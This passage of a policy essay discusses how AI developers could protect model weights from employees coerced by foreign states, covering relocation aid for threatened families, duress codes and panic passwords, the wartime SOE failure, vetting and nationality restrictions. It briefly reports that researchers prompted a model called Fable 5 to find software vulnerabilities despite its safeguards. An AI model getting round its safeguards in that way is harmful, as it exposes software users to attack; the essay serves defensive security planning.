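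If her parents couldn't leave, the cost would fall to about $276,000, because the company would pay for only one person's immigration and counselling and wouldn't pay for the move. The company is therefore likely to spend less on the families in the worst position.

A company with 3,000 staff and one such case a year would spend about $213 per employee a year. At the same rate, a start-up with 30 staff might face a case once in a century, but a single case could ruin it financially. If 50 start-ups of that size shared a fund, they would expect a case every two years and could each pay in about $6,400 a year. An outside administrator could run the fund so that fewer people at each start-up would know who had asked for help.

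Paying to move relatives could tempt someone to invent a threat. The company can limit this by paying airlines and landlords directly and by having the lawyer check that the story is plausible. It could also offer all staff immigration advice for their relatives, without requiring a report. If 5% of the 3,000 staff used this at $10,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million a year, more than twice as much as the single case. But some families could move before a state threatened them, and colleagues who heard that an engineer's parents were moving to Toronto would have no reason to suspect that she had reported a threat.

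## Duress codes and other covert distress signals

An employee can't use a reporting channel while someone is watching them. Suppose two men arrive at an engineer's flat, show her a live video of her parents with the police, and tell her to log in to work. A duress signal lets her appear to obey while warning her employer. She might enter an alternative PIN that logs her in as usual and silently alerts the security team.

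For a distress signal to work, she has to send it without the men noticing, and someone at the company has to believe it and respond without giving her away. Most of the research is about her part, but wartime experience suggests that the company's part is at least as hard.

### Panic passwords

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) examines the simplest design, in which a user has a normal password and a panic password that seems to work just as well. Some building alarms already use this design. If the code is 1234, for example, entering 1243 opens the door and silently calls for help.

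They assume the coercer knows how the scheme works, watches the user type, can make her log in again and can decide which password she uses first, but doesn't know which password is real.

Suppose a researcher has one real password and one panic password that silently raises an alarm. A coercer who wants to avoid the alarm gains nothing from a second login, because using both passwords is certain to trigger it. His best option is to make her write down both and pick one at random, which gives him a one in two chance of avoiding the alarm. If she has four panic passwords, his chance falls to one in five.

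A coercer who needs full access only once, and doesn't mind setting off an alarm, can make the victim use both the real code and the duress code. Clark and Hengartner give the example of a robber at a cash machine that responds to a panic PIN by dispensing marked notes. They propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different valid PINs within a short time, in either order. If only the panic PIN locked the account, the robber could tell which PIN was which.

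Unlike a robber, who has to leave, a patient coercer can wait for the account to unlock. To counter this, Clark and Hengartner suggest an almost unlimited supply of panic passwords. The real password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words raise the alarm. Many typing errors would produce something that isn't a word, which would bring up an ordinary error message.

A coercer can also gain access through a password reset by forcing someone to answer the security questions. Staff should therefore set and change their codes in person, somewhere safe.

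Little of this has been tested or used in practice. *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for strengthening stored passwords, notes that its design could support a panic password but does not evaluate the idea.

### Hiding whether someone obeyed

Election researchers have a stricter aim, which they call coercion resistance. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) applies the term to a voting system in which a coercer can't determine whether a voter obeyed. Stopping voters from proving how they voted isn't enough, since a coercer could still order them to abstain, or take their credentials and vote himself.

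One proposed voting system lets coerced voters hand over fake credentials. The system accepts a ballot cast with a fake credential but doesn't count it, and the voter later casts a real vote in private. The coercer learns only the total number of invalid ballots, so other people need to submit invalid ballots as cover.

In *Ask for Alice*, Imanda and Rasmussen (2023) design a distress signal for victims whose coercer watches their screen and controls the network. They hide the signal in a random number that a browser sends whenever it opens a secure connection to a website. Participating websites pass the signal to a trusted centre. They prove that a coercer who has recorded many connections can't tell whether one of them carried a signal.

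| Work | What the coercer knows or can do | What the scheme must keep from him |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hengartner | Knows the scheme, sees what the user types, chooses the number and order of logins | Which password is real, and the moment when the user sets it |
| Juels and colleagues | Knows the scheme, can demand credentials, controls a minority of the vote-counting authorities | The voter's registration, and a chance to vote anonymously |
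| Imanda and Rasmussen | Knows the scheme, controls the network, sees the screen and the contents of connections | The secret keys inside the device, and the user's enrolment |

All of these schemes require the employee to enrol in private, because a state that is already threatening her at that point can demand both codes.

Duress codes also don't help much if the coercer can check what he receives. In one American case, a court that knew about duress passwords ordered a suspect to use the true one, according to *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022). A suspect can easily evade such an order when nobody can tell the real contents from the false ones, but a state can test model weights by running them.

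Coercion resistance is much harder for theft than for voting, because a single vote is hidden in the total, whereas a state that orders a theft expects to receive a file. Covert signals are more promising against sabotage. If a state orders a researcher to plant a flaw, she can submit the change and secretly warn someone, who later removes it. The state can't see the company's code, though it might test the released model for the flaw.

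### Signals a company could use

| Signal | What should happen next | Danger if the coercer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative PIN or password | The system logs the person in as usual and silently alerts the security team | He demands the other codes, or punishes the person for trying |
| Agreed phrase in a call or message | The listener carries on normally, then raises the alarm | He may take it out on the person or on relatives who are with him |
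| Missed routine check, such as a traveller's daily message | The company tries an ordinary call, then treats continued silence as an alarm | Fairly low, unless he knows about the check and demands it |
| Signal from the second approver | The system shows the request as approved, but delays the transfer and alerts the security team | He may threaten both people, or demand a different approver |

A silent alert is usually the safest response because it changes nothing that the coercer can see. It may also be enough to protect model weights if the company limits how fast data can leave. At 1 megabit per second, an hour of copying would yield about 450 megabytes, less than 0.05% of a one-terabyte file. The company can let the copying start, then interrupt it with an outage that affects many people.

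Exporting a document that describes a training method would take only minutes, so small files need a delay before export. The delay, for example four hours, has to apply to every export of sensitive files, because a delay that only the panic PIN triggers would reveal the signal to the coercer.

Limited access is riskier, since a coercer who expects certain folders will notice they are missing. It works better at a company that already grants access one task at a time, because an employee can truthfully say her permission has lapsed.

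Decoy material is the hardest response to get right. Clark and Hengartner point out that a coercer can demand another login and compare what he sees. Fakes drawn from a fixed set will eventually repeat, and Clark and Hengartner don't solve the problem of producing convincing new ones. A fake model, like any doctored file, would put the employee's family at risk, so the company shouldn't use decoys without her agreement.

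Destroying data is even worse. Some phones let the owner set a duress PIN that erases everything. In 2026 US prosecutors charged a man with destroying property to prevent its seizure, saying he had given border officers such a PIN. An erased phone is also an obvious sign of defiance.

A code phrase works only if the listener knows it. Imanda and Rasmussen warn that a phrase that seems out of place can arouse suspicion. In Britain, people who feel unsafe in a bar can ask for "Angela", and although the phrase is public, it works because staff know how to respond. Wartime agents reportedly used a subtler signal on the telephone. The person answering said they were too busy for a visit if the hiding place was safe, and invited the caller over if the Germans had taken it. A company could similarly choose an ordinary answer to an ordinary question as its distress signal.

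Two-party authorisation also gives a coerced requester a chance to warn the approver, because the coercer may be sitting next to the requester but not the approver. The requester could put an agreed phrase in the request's purpose field. If the state is threatening both people, and each independently has a 50% chance of daring to signal, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will.

Employees should also decide in advance what they want the company to do if they send a distress signal. Sending the police might rescue someone whose attacker is in her flat, but could be disastrous if officials abroad are holding her parents and watching for a reaction. Imanda and Rasmussen's users supply information for responders when they enrol, and say how they would like to receive confirmation. A company could ask its employees for the same details and review the answers once a year.

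### How London ignored its captured agents

The best-known failure of a duress signal happened in the German-occupied Netherlands. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British agency that supported sabotage and resistance, parachuted agents into the country. Its radio operators put security checks in their messages, which were deliberate errors known only to the operator and London. A message without the checks meant that the Germans had captured the operator.

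On 6 March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator who had landed the previous November, and made him transmit to London. He left out his security checks and even worked the letters "CAU" and "GHT" into his messages. London still accepted them as genuine and asked for the coordinates of a drop zone for another agent, according to Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*.

The Germans met that agent and most of those who followed. They used captured operators to send invented news of sabotage and recruitment, which pleased London for about 18 months. According to Malcher, London believed there were 62 underground networks with around 420 Dutch members.

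Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that messages from the Netherlands contained no coding mistakes, unlike those from agents in hiding in other countries. He suspected that German experts were writing them. A colleague ended one transmission with "HH", the usual German sign-off, short for "Heil Hitler", and the operator at the other end automatically sent "HH" back. Marks then sent a message so garbled that only a skilled codebreaker could read it, and received a reply. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but his superiors took months to act.

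In autumn 1943 two captured agents escaped and reached Switzerland, where they told Dutch diplomats what had happened. The Germans sent London a message falsely claiming that the two had changed sides. When the men arrived in England, the British locked them up until after the Normandy landings. The operation ended on 1 April 1944, when the Germans sent SOE a mocking message. The Germans had captured 54 agents, of whom four survived, and shot down 12 British aircraft returning from SOE missions.

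Another British agency, the foreign intelligence service MI6, did act on this kind of signal. A few weeks before Lauwers's capture, the Germans caught Willem van der Reyden, who worked for MI6. He handed over his code, as his instructions allowed, but left out his security check when they made him transmit. MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*.

SOE may have found the omission easy to dismiss because frightened operators working in a hurry often forgot their checks. The Dutch section also wanted its networks to be real. Van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would call this "tunnel vision" and notes that other SOE sections missed similar signs. In France in 1943, after the Germans captured the operator Gilbert Norman, London responded to a missing check by telling him to be more careful. The Germans learned from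 the reply that he had withheld a check.

Receivers can also expose a signal by publicising it. In 1968 North Korea captured the crew of the USS Pueblo and photographed them for propaganda. The men raised their middle fingers and told their guards it was a Hawaiian good-luck sign. After Time magazine explained the gesture to its readers, the guards beat the crew severely.

In these cases the signal was good enough and the receiver was at fault, which is a good reason to spend as much effort on the response as on the code. The cases don't prove that receivers fail more often than signals do, because a prisoner whose captors spotted the signal, or who never dared to send one, is less likely to appear in the records.

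SOE let the section whose success was in question judge the warnings. An AI company should instead send alarms to a duty officer with no stake in the project, who has to treat each one as real until a check shows it is false. The officer should be able to stop a transfer without the project leader's permission. Nobody should mention the alarm to the employee by phone or email, or tell her that she entered the wrong PIN.

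### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a company gives 1,000 staff a panic PIN, and each logs in 250 times a year. If they enter it by mistake once in 10,000 logins, there will be 25 false alarms a year. If a real case occurs once in ten years, the company will have 250 false alarms for each real one.

Twenty-five alarms a year isn't much work, but after several years without a real one, the duty officer may assume that the next is a mistake too, as SOE did with missing security checks.

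Asking for confirmation can help catch false alarms. When an American pilot sets the transponder to 7500, the code for a hijacking, air traffic controllers ask the pilot to verify it. A pilot who chose the code by accident can say so. If the pilot confirms it or doesn't answer, the controllers ask no further questions and notify the authorities, so a pilot under threat can keep the alarm going without saying anything.

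A company could do something similar by asking for the PIN twice. It would have to ask everyone twice, because asking again only after a panic PIN would reveal the signal. If mistakes were independent, someone would accidentally enter the panic PIN twice only about once in 400 years. But people who have confused their two codes will probably repeat the mistake.

Such confusion does occur. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) reports a user study of fake voting credentials in which 92% of the 120 people who saw the credentials avoided the key mistake of thinking a fake one could cast a real vote. About 4% probably finished without understanding what the credentials were for. These people were calm, and an employee under threat may do worse. The table below assumes that one mistake in 25 comes from someone who will repeat it, and that a coerced employee always uses the panic PIN.

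| When staff enter the PIN | False alarms a year | False alarms per real case | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at every login | 25 | 250 | 0.4% |
| Twice, at every login | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Once, only for 1,000 sensitive requests a year | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| Twice, only for those requests | 0.004 | 0.04 | 96% |

Limiting the PIN to sensitive requests helps even more than asking for it twice, and is less of a nuisance. The company would not detect a coercer who only wanted to read an employee's email, but he would do much less damage.

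A coercer who knows that the system asks twice could make the employee enter one code the first time and the other the second, which would look like an innocent slip. The company should therefore still look into cases where the duress code is entered only once. It can do this without contacting the employee, for example by checking where the login came from and what the person asked for.

The 1,000-person company can also keep its duty officer alert with drills. If volunteers use the panic PIN 25 times a year without warning, half of all alarms will require a full response. Each drill will also show how long someone takes to act.

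Cash machines are a discouraging precedent. The US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for them in 2010 and found that no bank had ever introduced one. It concluded that the cost probably outweighed any effect on crime. An AI company has far fewer users than a bank and far more to lose from a single theft, so duress codes may be worth the cost there.

A willing thief might deliberately raise a false alarm with the panic PIN so that he could later say a foreign state had forced him. This would be a poor trick, because the alarm would alert the company to the theft. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016), in *Chill-Pass*, propose detecting stress during login through the body's responses to music, partly to catch insiders who falsely claim they were coerced. But many things besides coercion cause stress, and few staff would want their employer to monitor their bodies.

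### Threats that last for months

Duress signals suit situations in which someone is watching the employee and expects a result soon. Examples include an intruder in her home, officials questioning her at an airport, and a gang holding her husband while she goes to the office. In the last case, the signal might give the police time to find him.

A state that works through relatives abroad usually pressures an employee for weeks or months. Nobody is watching her for most of that time, so she could report the threat through the ordinary channel and give far more detail than she could by entering a PIN. If she doesn't report it, she probably fears for her parents or her job, and a secret code doesn't remove either fear.

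A panic PIN might stop one transfer, but state officials can then ask the researcher's mother why the file never arrived and demand another attempt. Clark and Hengartner's unlimited supply of panic passwords solves this problem only when the coercer can't check the result, as with a vote.

The signal can still help an employee who has said nothing for months and panics when an official stays on the line and tells her to send the file immediately. Using the code would stop the transfer and alert the company that she needs help. A company with an amnesty policy should count using the code as a report, so that she doesn't lose protection because she couldn't speak freely.

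### AI developers

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses or plans to use duress codes. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires an alarm system in rooms with protected information but apparently not a covert distress signal. Companies may have codes and prefer not to discuss them, so their silence is weak evidence that they have none. They have little reason to hide a code's existence, though, because a well-designed code works even if the coercer knows it exists.

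A company that followed the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would already have much of what a duress code needs. The draft calls for guards to respond to intrusion alarms within five minutes in rooms where protected material lies outside locked containers. The same guards could respond when someone enters a panic PIN at the door. For remote work, the company could begin with the few dozen people who can request or approve access to weights. Each would need a panic PIN and a private session to set it up, and a duty officer would need to have practised what to do.

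## Whether these measures are enough without nationality restrictions

None of the measures described so far excludes anyone by nationality, which some American politicians think is a mistake. Leading AI developers don't yet claim they can stop a coerced employee with persistent access to model weights, so it is reasonable to ask why they should give that access to people a hostile state can easily threaten.

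### The case for restrictions

A state has more power over its own nationals than over anyone else. Lyons (2026) writes in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that Chinese citizens face imprisonment if they refuse government requests under the 2017 National Intelligence Law. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage. Chinese police can arrest a researcher's parents, and her employer can do little for relatives who cannot leave.

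Access controls also can't stop a researcher from sharing what she knows. Researchers at leading AI companies told the consultancy Gladstone AI that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

Finally, a company can reverse a wrongful exclusion more easily than it can recover from the theft of a model. If one theft could do enormous and permanent damage, preventing it might justify a large number of unfair exclusions.

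Suppose five people can approve access to the weights. Two are nationals of a coercive state and have parents there, and each has a 3% chance a year of giving in to a threat. The other three have a 0.5% chance each. These figures are invented. The last column assumes that the state targets the two with parents there in the same year, once every ten years, and that each still has an average risk of 3% a year.

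| Who holds access | At least one coerced | At least two, independent risks | At least two, one campaign against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five people above | 7.3% | 0.18% | 1.0% |
| The two nationals replaced by people at 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| The same, but one replacement is a naturalised citizen with parents there | 4.9% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

If one person can steal the weights alone, barring the two nationals cuts the yearly risk of theft by almost five percentage points. If a theft takes two people, it cuts the risk by less than 0.2 points, or about one point if the state runs campaigns. So barring nationals is most useful at a company that hasn't finished its access controls.

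In the last row, the bar loses half its value in the first column because it applies only by citizenship, while the state chooses its targets on other grounds. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy, and many of them are American citizens. Supporters of a bar could reply that half the benefit is still worth having.

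### Who wants them

The clearest advocate of nationality restrictions is Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. In January 2026 he and ten other senators wrote to the Energy Department asking it to ban Chinese nationals from its 17 national laboratories, whose research includes AI and nuclear weapons. *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Cotton's office, argues that vetting isn't enough because the department has too few staff to vet the roughly 3,200 Chinese nationals it approved for access in fiscal 2024, China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, and China can compel even scientists who don't work for it.

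An AI company where only a few dozen people have access to the weights doesn't have the staffing problem. Vetting can miss hidden ties in anyone, including citizens. The argument about compulsion is much stronger, because no background check can reveal a threat that nobody has made yet. But the senators also wrote that Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", and their letter offers no evidence for such a sweeping claim.

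In June, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again, citing about 2,100 formal jobs and 1,300 long-term research assignments held by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). Their GATE Act, introduced in March 2025, would restrict laboratory access for nationals of adversarial countries. The House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would deny intelligence funding to national laboratories that don't restrict nationals of designated countries, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reports.

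These proposals cover government laboratories, not private companies. But in April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employ, how many can access model weights, and which roles are closed to them. Senator Banks's office published the full letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). A company can answer without excluding anyone, but zero is clearly the most comfortable number to report.

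According to The Information, Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes that report and makes the fullest argument for an alternative to a ban.

Some people who take a hard line on China don't ask for Chinese nationals to be barred. David Feith, who worked on technology and China policy under Trump, told the House Intelligence Committee that security at AI companies should address privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. He also asks for government help with vetting in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. Lyons wants companies to have federal authority to check employees for foreign influence, but he calls Chinese nationals "often the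 first victims" of the Chinese system. He proposes an "off-ramp" that would let a researcher report coercion and receive protection instead of prosecution.

### Who would leave, and where they would go

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had their first degree from a Chinese university, up from 29% five years earlier. A senior researcher at one leading company told Gladstone AI that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were foreign-born.

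These figures don't measure the share of researchers that a nationality bar would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens, and people with Chinese degrees aren't necessarily Chinese citizens. Companies don't publish staff numbers by citizenship, and conference authors may differ from company staff. Still, a rule that kept all foreign nationals away from advanced models would probably remove a large part of the research staff, whereas a rule about who may hold the weights would affect a handful of people.

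Researchers excluded by nationality can work elsewhere, and China recruits them through state programmes such as Qiming. Nobody knows how many would go, though more China-born scientists left the United States after the China Initiative began.

The best-known warning against exclusion is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech. In 1950 the US authorities withdrew his security clearance because they suspected him of communist ties. They kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave. He went on to lead China's missile programme. This case shows that exclusion can also be irreversible, though one case can't show how often that happens.

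If a company has 50 researchers from a coercive state, each with the 3% yearly risk assumed earlier, the state would coerce an average of 1.5 of them a year. If a nationality bar pushed five of the 50 into jobs with that state's own developers, as many people would take their knowledge there as the state would otherwise coerce in more than three years. The five would also bring skills that a researcher under threat can't pass on over the phone. This argument is much weaker against a bar on new hires, who don't know any secrets yet.

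Restrictions could also discourage reporting, even by naturalised citizens, who would keep their access under a citizenship rule but might expect to be next.

### Citizens in the espionage record

Good data on citizens' share of spying is hard to find. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has compiled more than 200 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify who was responsible, 49% involved Chinese government or military employees, 41% private Chinese citizens and 10% people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Many of the government employees were hackers, whom no hiring rule would affect. Among the cases that didn't involve government employees, about one in five involved someone a bar on Chinese nationals would miss.

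The true share could be higher or lower than that. According to Lyons, the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year against thousands of incidents, and companies never report most thefts. Investigators who watch Chinese nationals more closely will catch more of them. If they were three times as likely to catch a Chinese national as an American, a true share of 57% would look like 80%.

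Even so, the cases probably show a higher risk per person. Suppose Chinese nationals are 5% of the people with access to valuable technology and commit 57% of the thefts for China that don't involve officials. They would then be, on average, about 25 times as likely as others with access to commit such a theft. Opponents of restrictions shouldn't deny this, because it is a sensible reason to expect China to approach its own nationals first.

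But a risk 25 times as high can still be very small. The think tank's figures imply that fewer than 100 private Chinese citizens were involved in recorded cases over two decades, while well over a million Chinese nationals must have studied or worked in the United States. Even if 100 cases went undetected for each one on record, fewer than 1% of those nationals would have been involved. A researcher with access to a leading model is presumably at higher risk, because she is a far more attractive target than the average student.

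These counts include cases driven by greed, ambition or patriotism as well as coercion. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was building a business in China. Charles Lieber, the American chemist who hid his paid work for a Chinese university, wanted money and recognition. Studies of Americans who spied since the Second World War find that coercion was rarely the motive, but they leave out people who reported a threat and never became spies. So although the record is decent evidence that citizens spy too, it is very poor evidence about which employees a state could coerce.

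### What discrimination law allows

American law treats citizenship and national origin differently. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that this doesn't in itself stop employers from requiring citizenship. A rule that accepts French and Indian nationals but refuses Chinese ones looks much more like discrimination by national origin.

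Immigration law separately forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and some permanent residents, so it does not cover workers on H-1B visas. The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination.

A company that restricts staff by nationality on its own initiative takes more legal risk than one that obeys an official order. Export rules don't justify every restriction. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens who had permission to work. The Justice Department also sued SpaceX that year for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, though it dropped the case in 2025. Britain is stricter because its Equality Act counts nationality as part of race,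 so an American company couldn't simply extend a ban to its London office.

These laws limit employers but not Congress. American courts usually give the federal government wide latitude in how it treats foreigners, so the legal objection would largely disappear if Congress required employers to bar certain nationalities.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed something close to a ban on all foreign nationals, though for reasons unrelated to coercion.

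On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply, and the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models. Technically, the department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share either of the two models covered with any foreign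 person.

Accounts of the order use both "foreign national" and "foreign person". Under the export rules, permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an employee with a green card might have kept access if the order covered foreign persons and lost it if the order covered foreign nationals.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all of them. Its own foreign staff also lost access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it.

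Anthropic complied but objected that the flaw was minor and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter that Sunday arguing that the ability was normal for any model that writes secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, said the usual remedy was to tell the company and let it fix the flaw.

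Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Its engineers apparently had to do this while foreign colleagues couldn't use the model. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

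The order tested how easily a company can apply a nationality rule at short notice, and Anthropic couldn't apply one to its customers at all. Such a rule is easier to apply to staff, since employers hold their immigration papers. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. Because the order was meant to deal with a flaw in a product, it didn't test whether a nationality bar protects against coerced insiders.

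A company with Canadian staff sued the government over its loss of access. In August, a group of senators criticised the government's process, transparency and strategy in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The episode also gave competitors an opportunity. Senators warned that unpredictable controls encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models, the government technology site MeriTalk reports. It isn't known whether any researcher left because of the order, but the government lifted it only for those two models, so foreign employees can't rule out another order.

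### Vetting by access, contacts and conduct

For decades, other industries have used an approach from export law that falls between barring nationalities and not vetting anyone.

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover technology with both civilian and military uses. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that colleague's country, called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence first. Showing a document, explaining a method aloud or granting access to source code can all count.

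AI models complicate this because they can produce controlled information on demand. Just Security gives the example of testing an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or hacking. If the model answers, the tester may receive controlled information, even when the model itself isn't controlled.

Companies manage deemed exports through technology control plans, written rules on who may see controlled material and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An aerospace company logs who opened which file, whereas Just Security recommends that AI companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

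The screening can be based on what people do instead of where they were born. Under a provision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter State Department rules for military technology, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. The employer can instead check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

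Just Security suggests three levels of scrutiny.

| Access | Check | Likely effect on a researcher with parents in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and names against government lists | None |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking knowledge | Review of travel, contacts and finances | Extra questions, and perhaps refusal |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and criteria like those for security clearances | Probably refusal, unless the company adapts the criteria |

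Experts seem to think better vetting is useful but not urgent. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted included vetting for sensitive AI access among the field's priorities, but not in the top ten.

The government would have to help with the most demanding checks, because companies can't see intelligence files. Trump's June memorandum on partnerships with AI companies offers such help. But according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told a House hearing in July that counterintelligence had fallen behind, and the White House hasn't set up a dedicated framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum technology. A Senate bill would start a three-year pilot for sharing threat intelligence with leading AI developers and open a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's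 *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cotton's own committee wrote the bill, and its AI section doesn't limit whom companies may employ.

### The California law on background checks

Most leading AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays someone else to investigate a candidate. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what kind of investigation it is, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report.

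Lyons told senators that the state law in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns, which he said nobody should do. He wants Congress to override the law. Just Security prefers a narrow override for defined sensitive roles, or having the government keep the secret material and give the company only a recommendation.

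The right to a copy of the report also protects honest candidates. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator can attach one engineer's record to another. A candidate who is told only "not recommended" can't spot and correct the mistake. Secret recommendations could also hide a nationality bar, because nobody outside the government would know if reviewers were turning down everyone with a Chinese passport. If Congress overrides the state law, it could still let candidates appeal to a reviewer who can see the secret material.

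### Whether graded vetting excludes people anyway

Suppose 100 people apply for work that requires a review of contacts, and 20 of them are from China. Nearly all of the Chinese applicants phone their parents and visit them when they can, so the review flags 18 of the 20. It also flags four of the other 80 applicants. If the company refuses everyone it flags, it accepts 10% of the Chinese applicants and 95% of the rest. The results would be close to those of a ban, even though the company has no nationality rule.

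American courts can treat such a gap as evidence of discrimination if the employer can't justify the test. Federal agencies largely stopped bringing these cases after a presidential order in 2025, but employees can still sue.

A company can avoid most of this by responding to a flag with safeguards instead of refusal. The reviewer should ask what would happen if a state coerced this person tomorrow. If she couldn't move the weights without a randomly chosen second person, the company could give her the job and offer advice to her family. If she could move them alone, the company needs to redesign the job, whoever holds it. Reviewers should still refuse people who lie about their affiliations or hide payments, since people can avoid doing these things.

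As with need-to-know groups, someone outside the team should check refusals for patterns. Reports of threats should never count against anyone in vetting.

Even thorough vetting misses things. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. An employee with a clean record may also receive threats after being vetted, so vetting can't replace limits on access.

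Some exclusion would remain under any plan that obeys current law. The Commerce Department's rules let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each of them needs a separate application and has to stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. ITAR is stricter, because the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

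The two sets of rules also define nationality differently. The Commerce Department uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a Chinese-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. ITAR counts every citizenship the person has held, so it also treats that engineer as Chinese.

Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the models in general. This is a nationality restriction, though a narrow one that the law already requires. A company should apply it only where its lawyers can identify the rule that requires it, and should give the people affected equally good work.

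### Weights, sabotage and knowledge

The case for a bar depends on what the company is trying to protect.

| Harm | What a nationality bar adds | What the other measures can do | How many people a bar would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A lot if one person can act alone, little if two must | Could stop most attempts once they work | A few dozen |
| Sabotage | Fewer people to coerce, but no help in finding flaws | Catch some flaws through review, and undo damage from saved copies | Most researchers and engineers |
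| Loss of knowledge | Fewer people to coerce, but some leave with what they know | Limit what each person knows, and encourage reporting | Everyone in closed projects |

The best way to protect model weights is to ensure that no one person can take them. A nationality bar is a substitute for controls that don't work yet, so a company that thinks it needs one should first ask why a single person can still get the file. Cutting the number of people with access from 40 to five does more than barring a few of the 40, and it applies to everyone.

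If a company can't fix its controls quickly, there is a reasonable argument for temporarily keeping the employees most exposed to coercion out of a few roles with custody of the model weights. Exposure should be judged by whether an employee has close relatives within a coercive state's reach, whatever passport the employee holds. Even this restriction would mostly affect people from a few countries, so it should end on a fixed date or when an outside tester confirms that no individual can take the weights.

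A nationality bar is poorly suited to preventing sabotage, because so many people can change code or data that the bar would have to cover most of the technical staff. Reviewing changes and keeping backups also deal with honest mistakes and damage by AI agents, which a nationality bar could not prevent.

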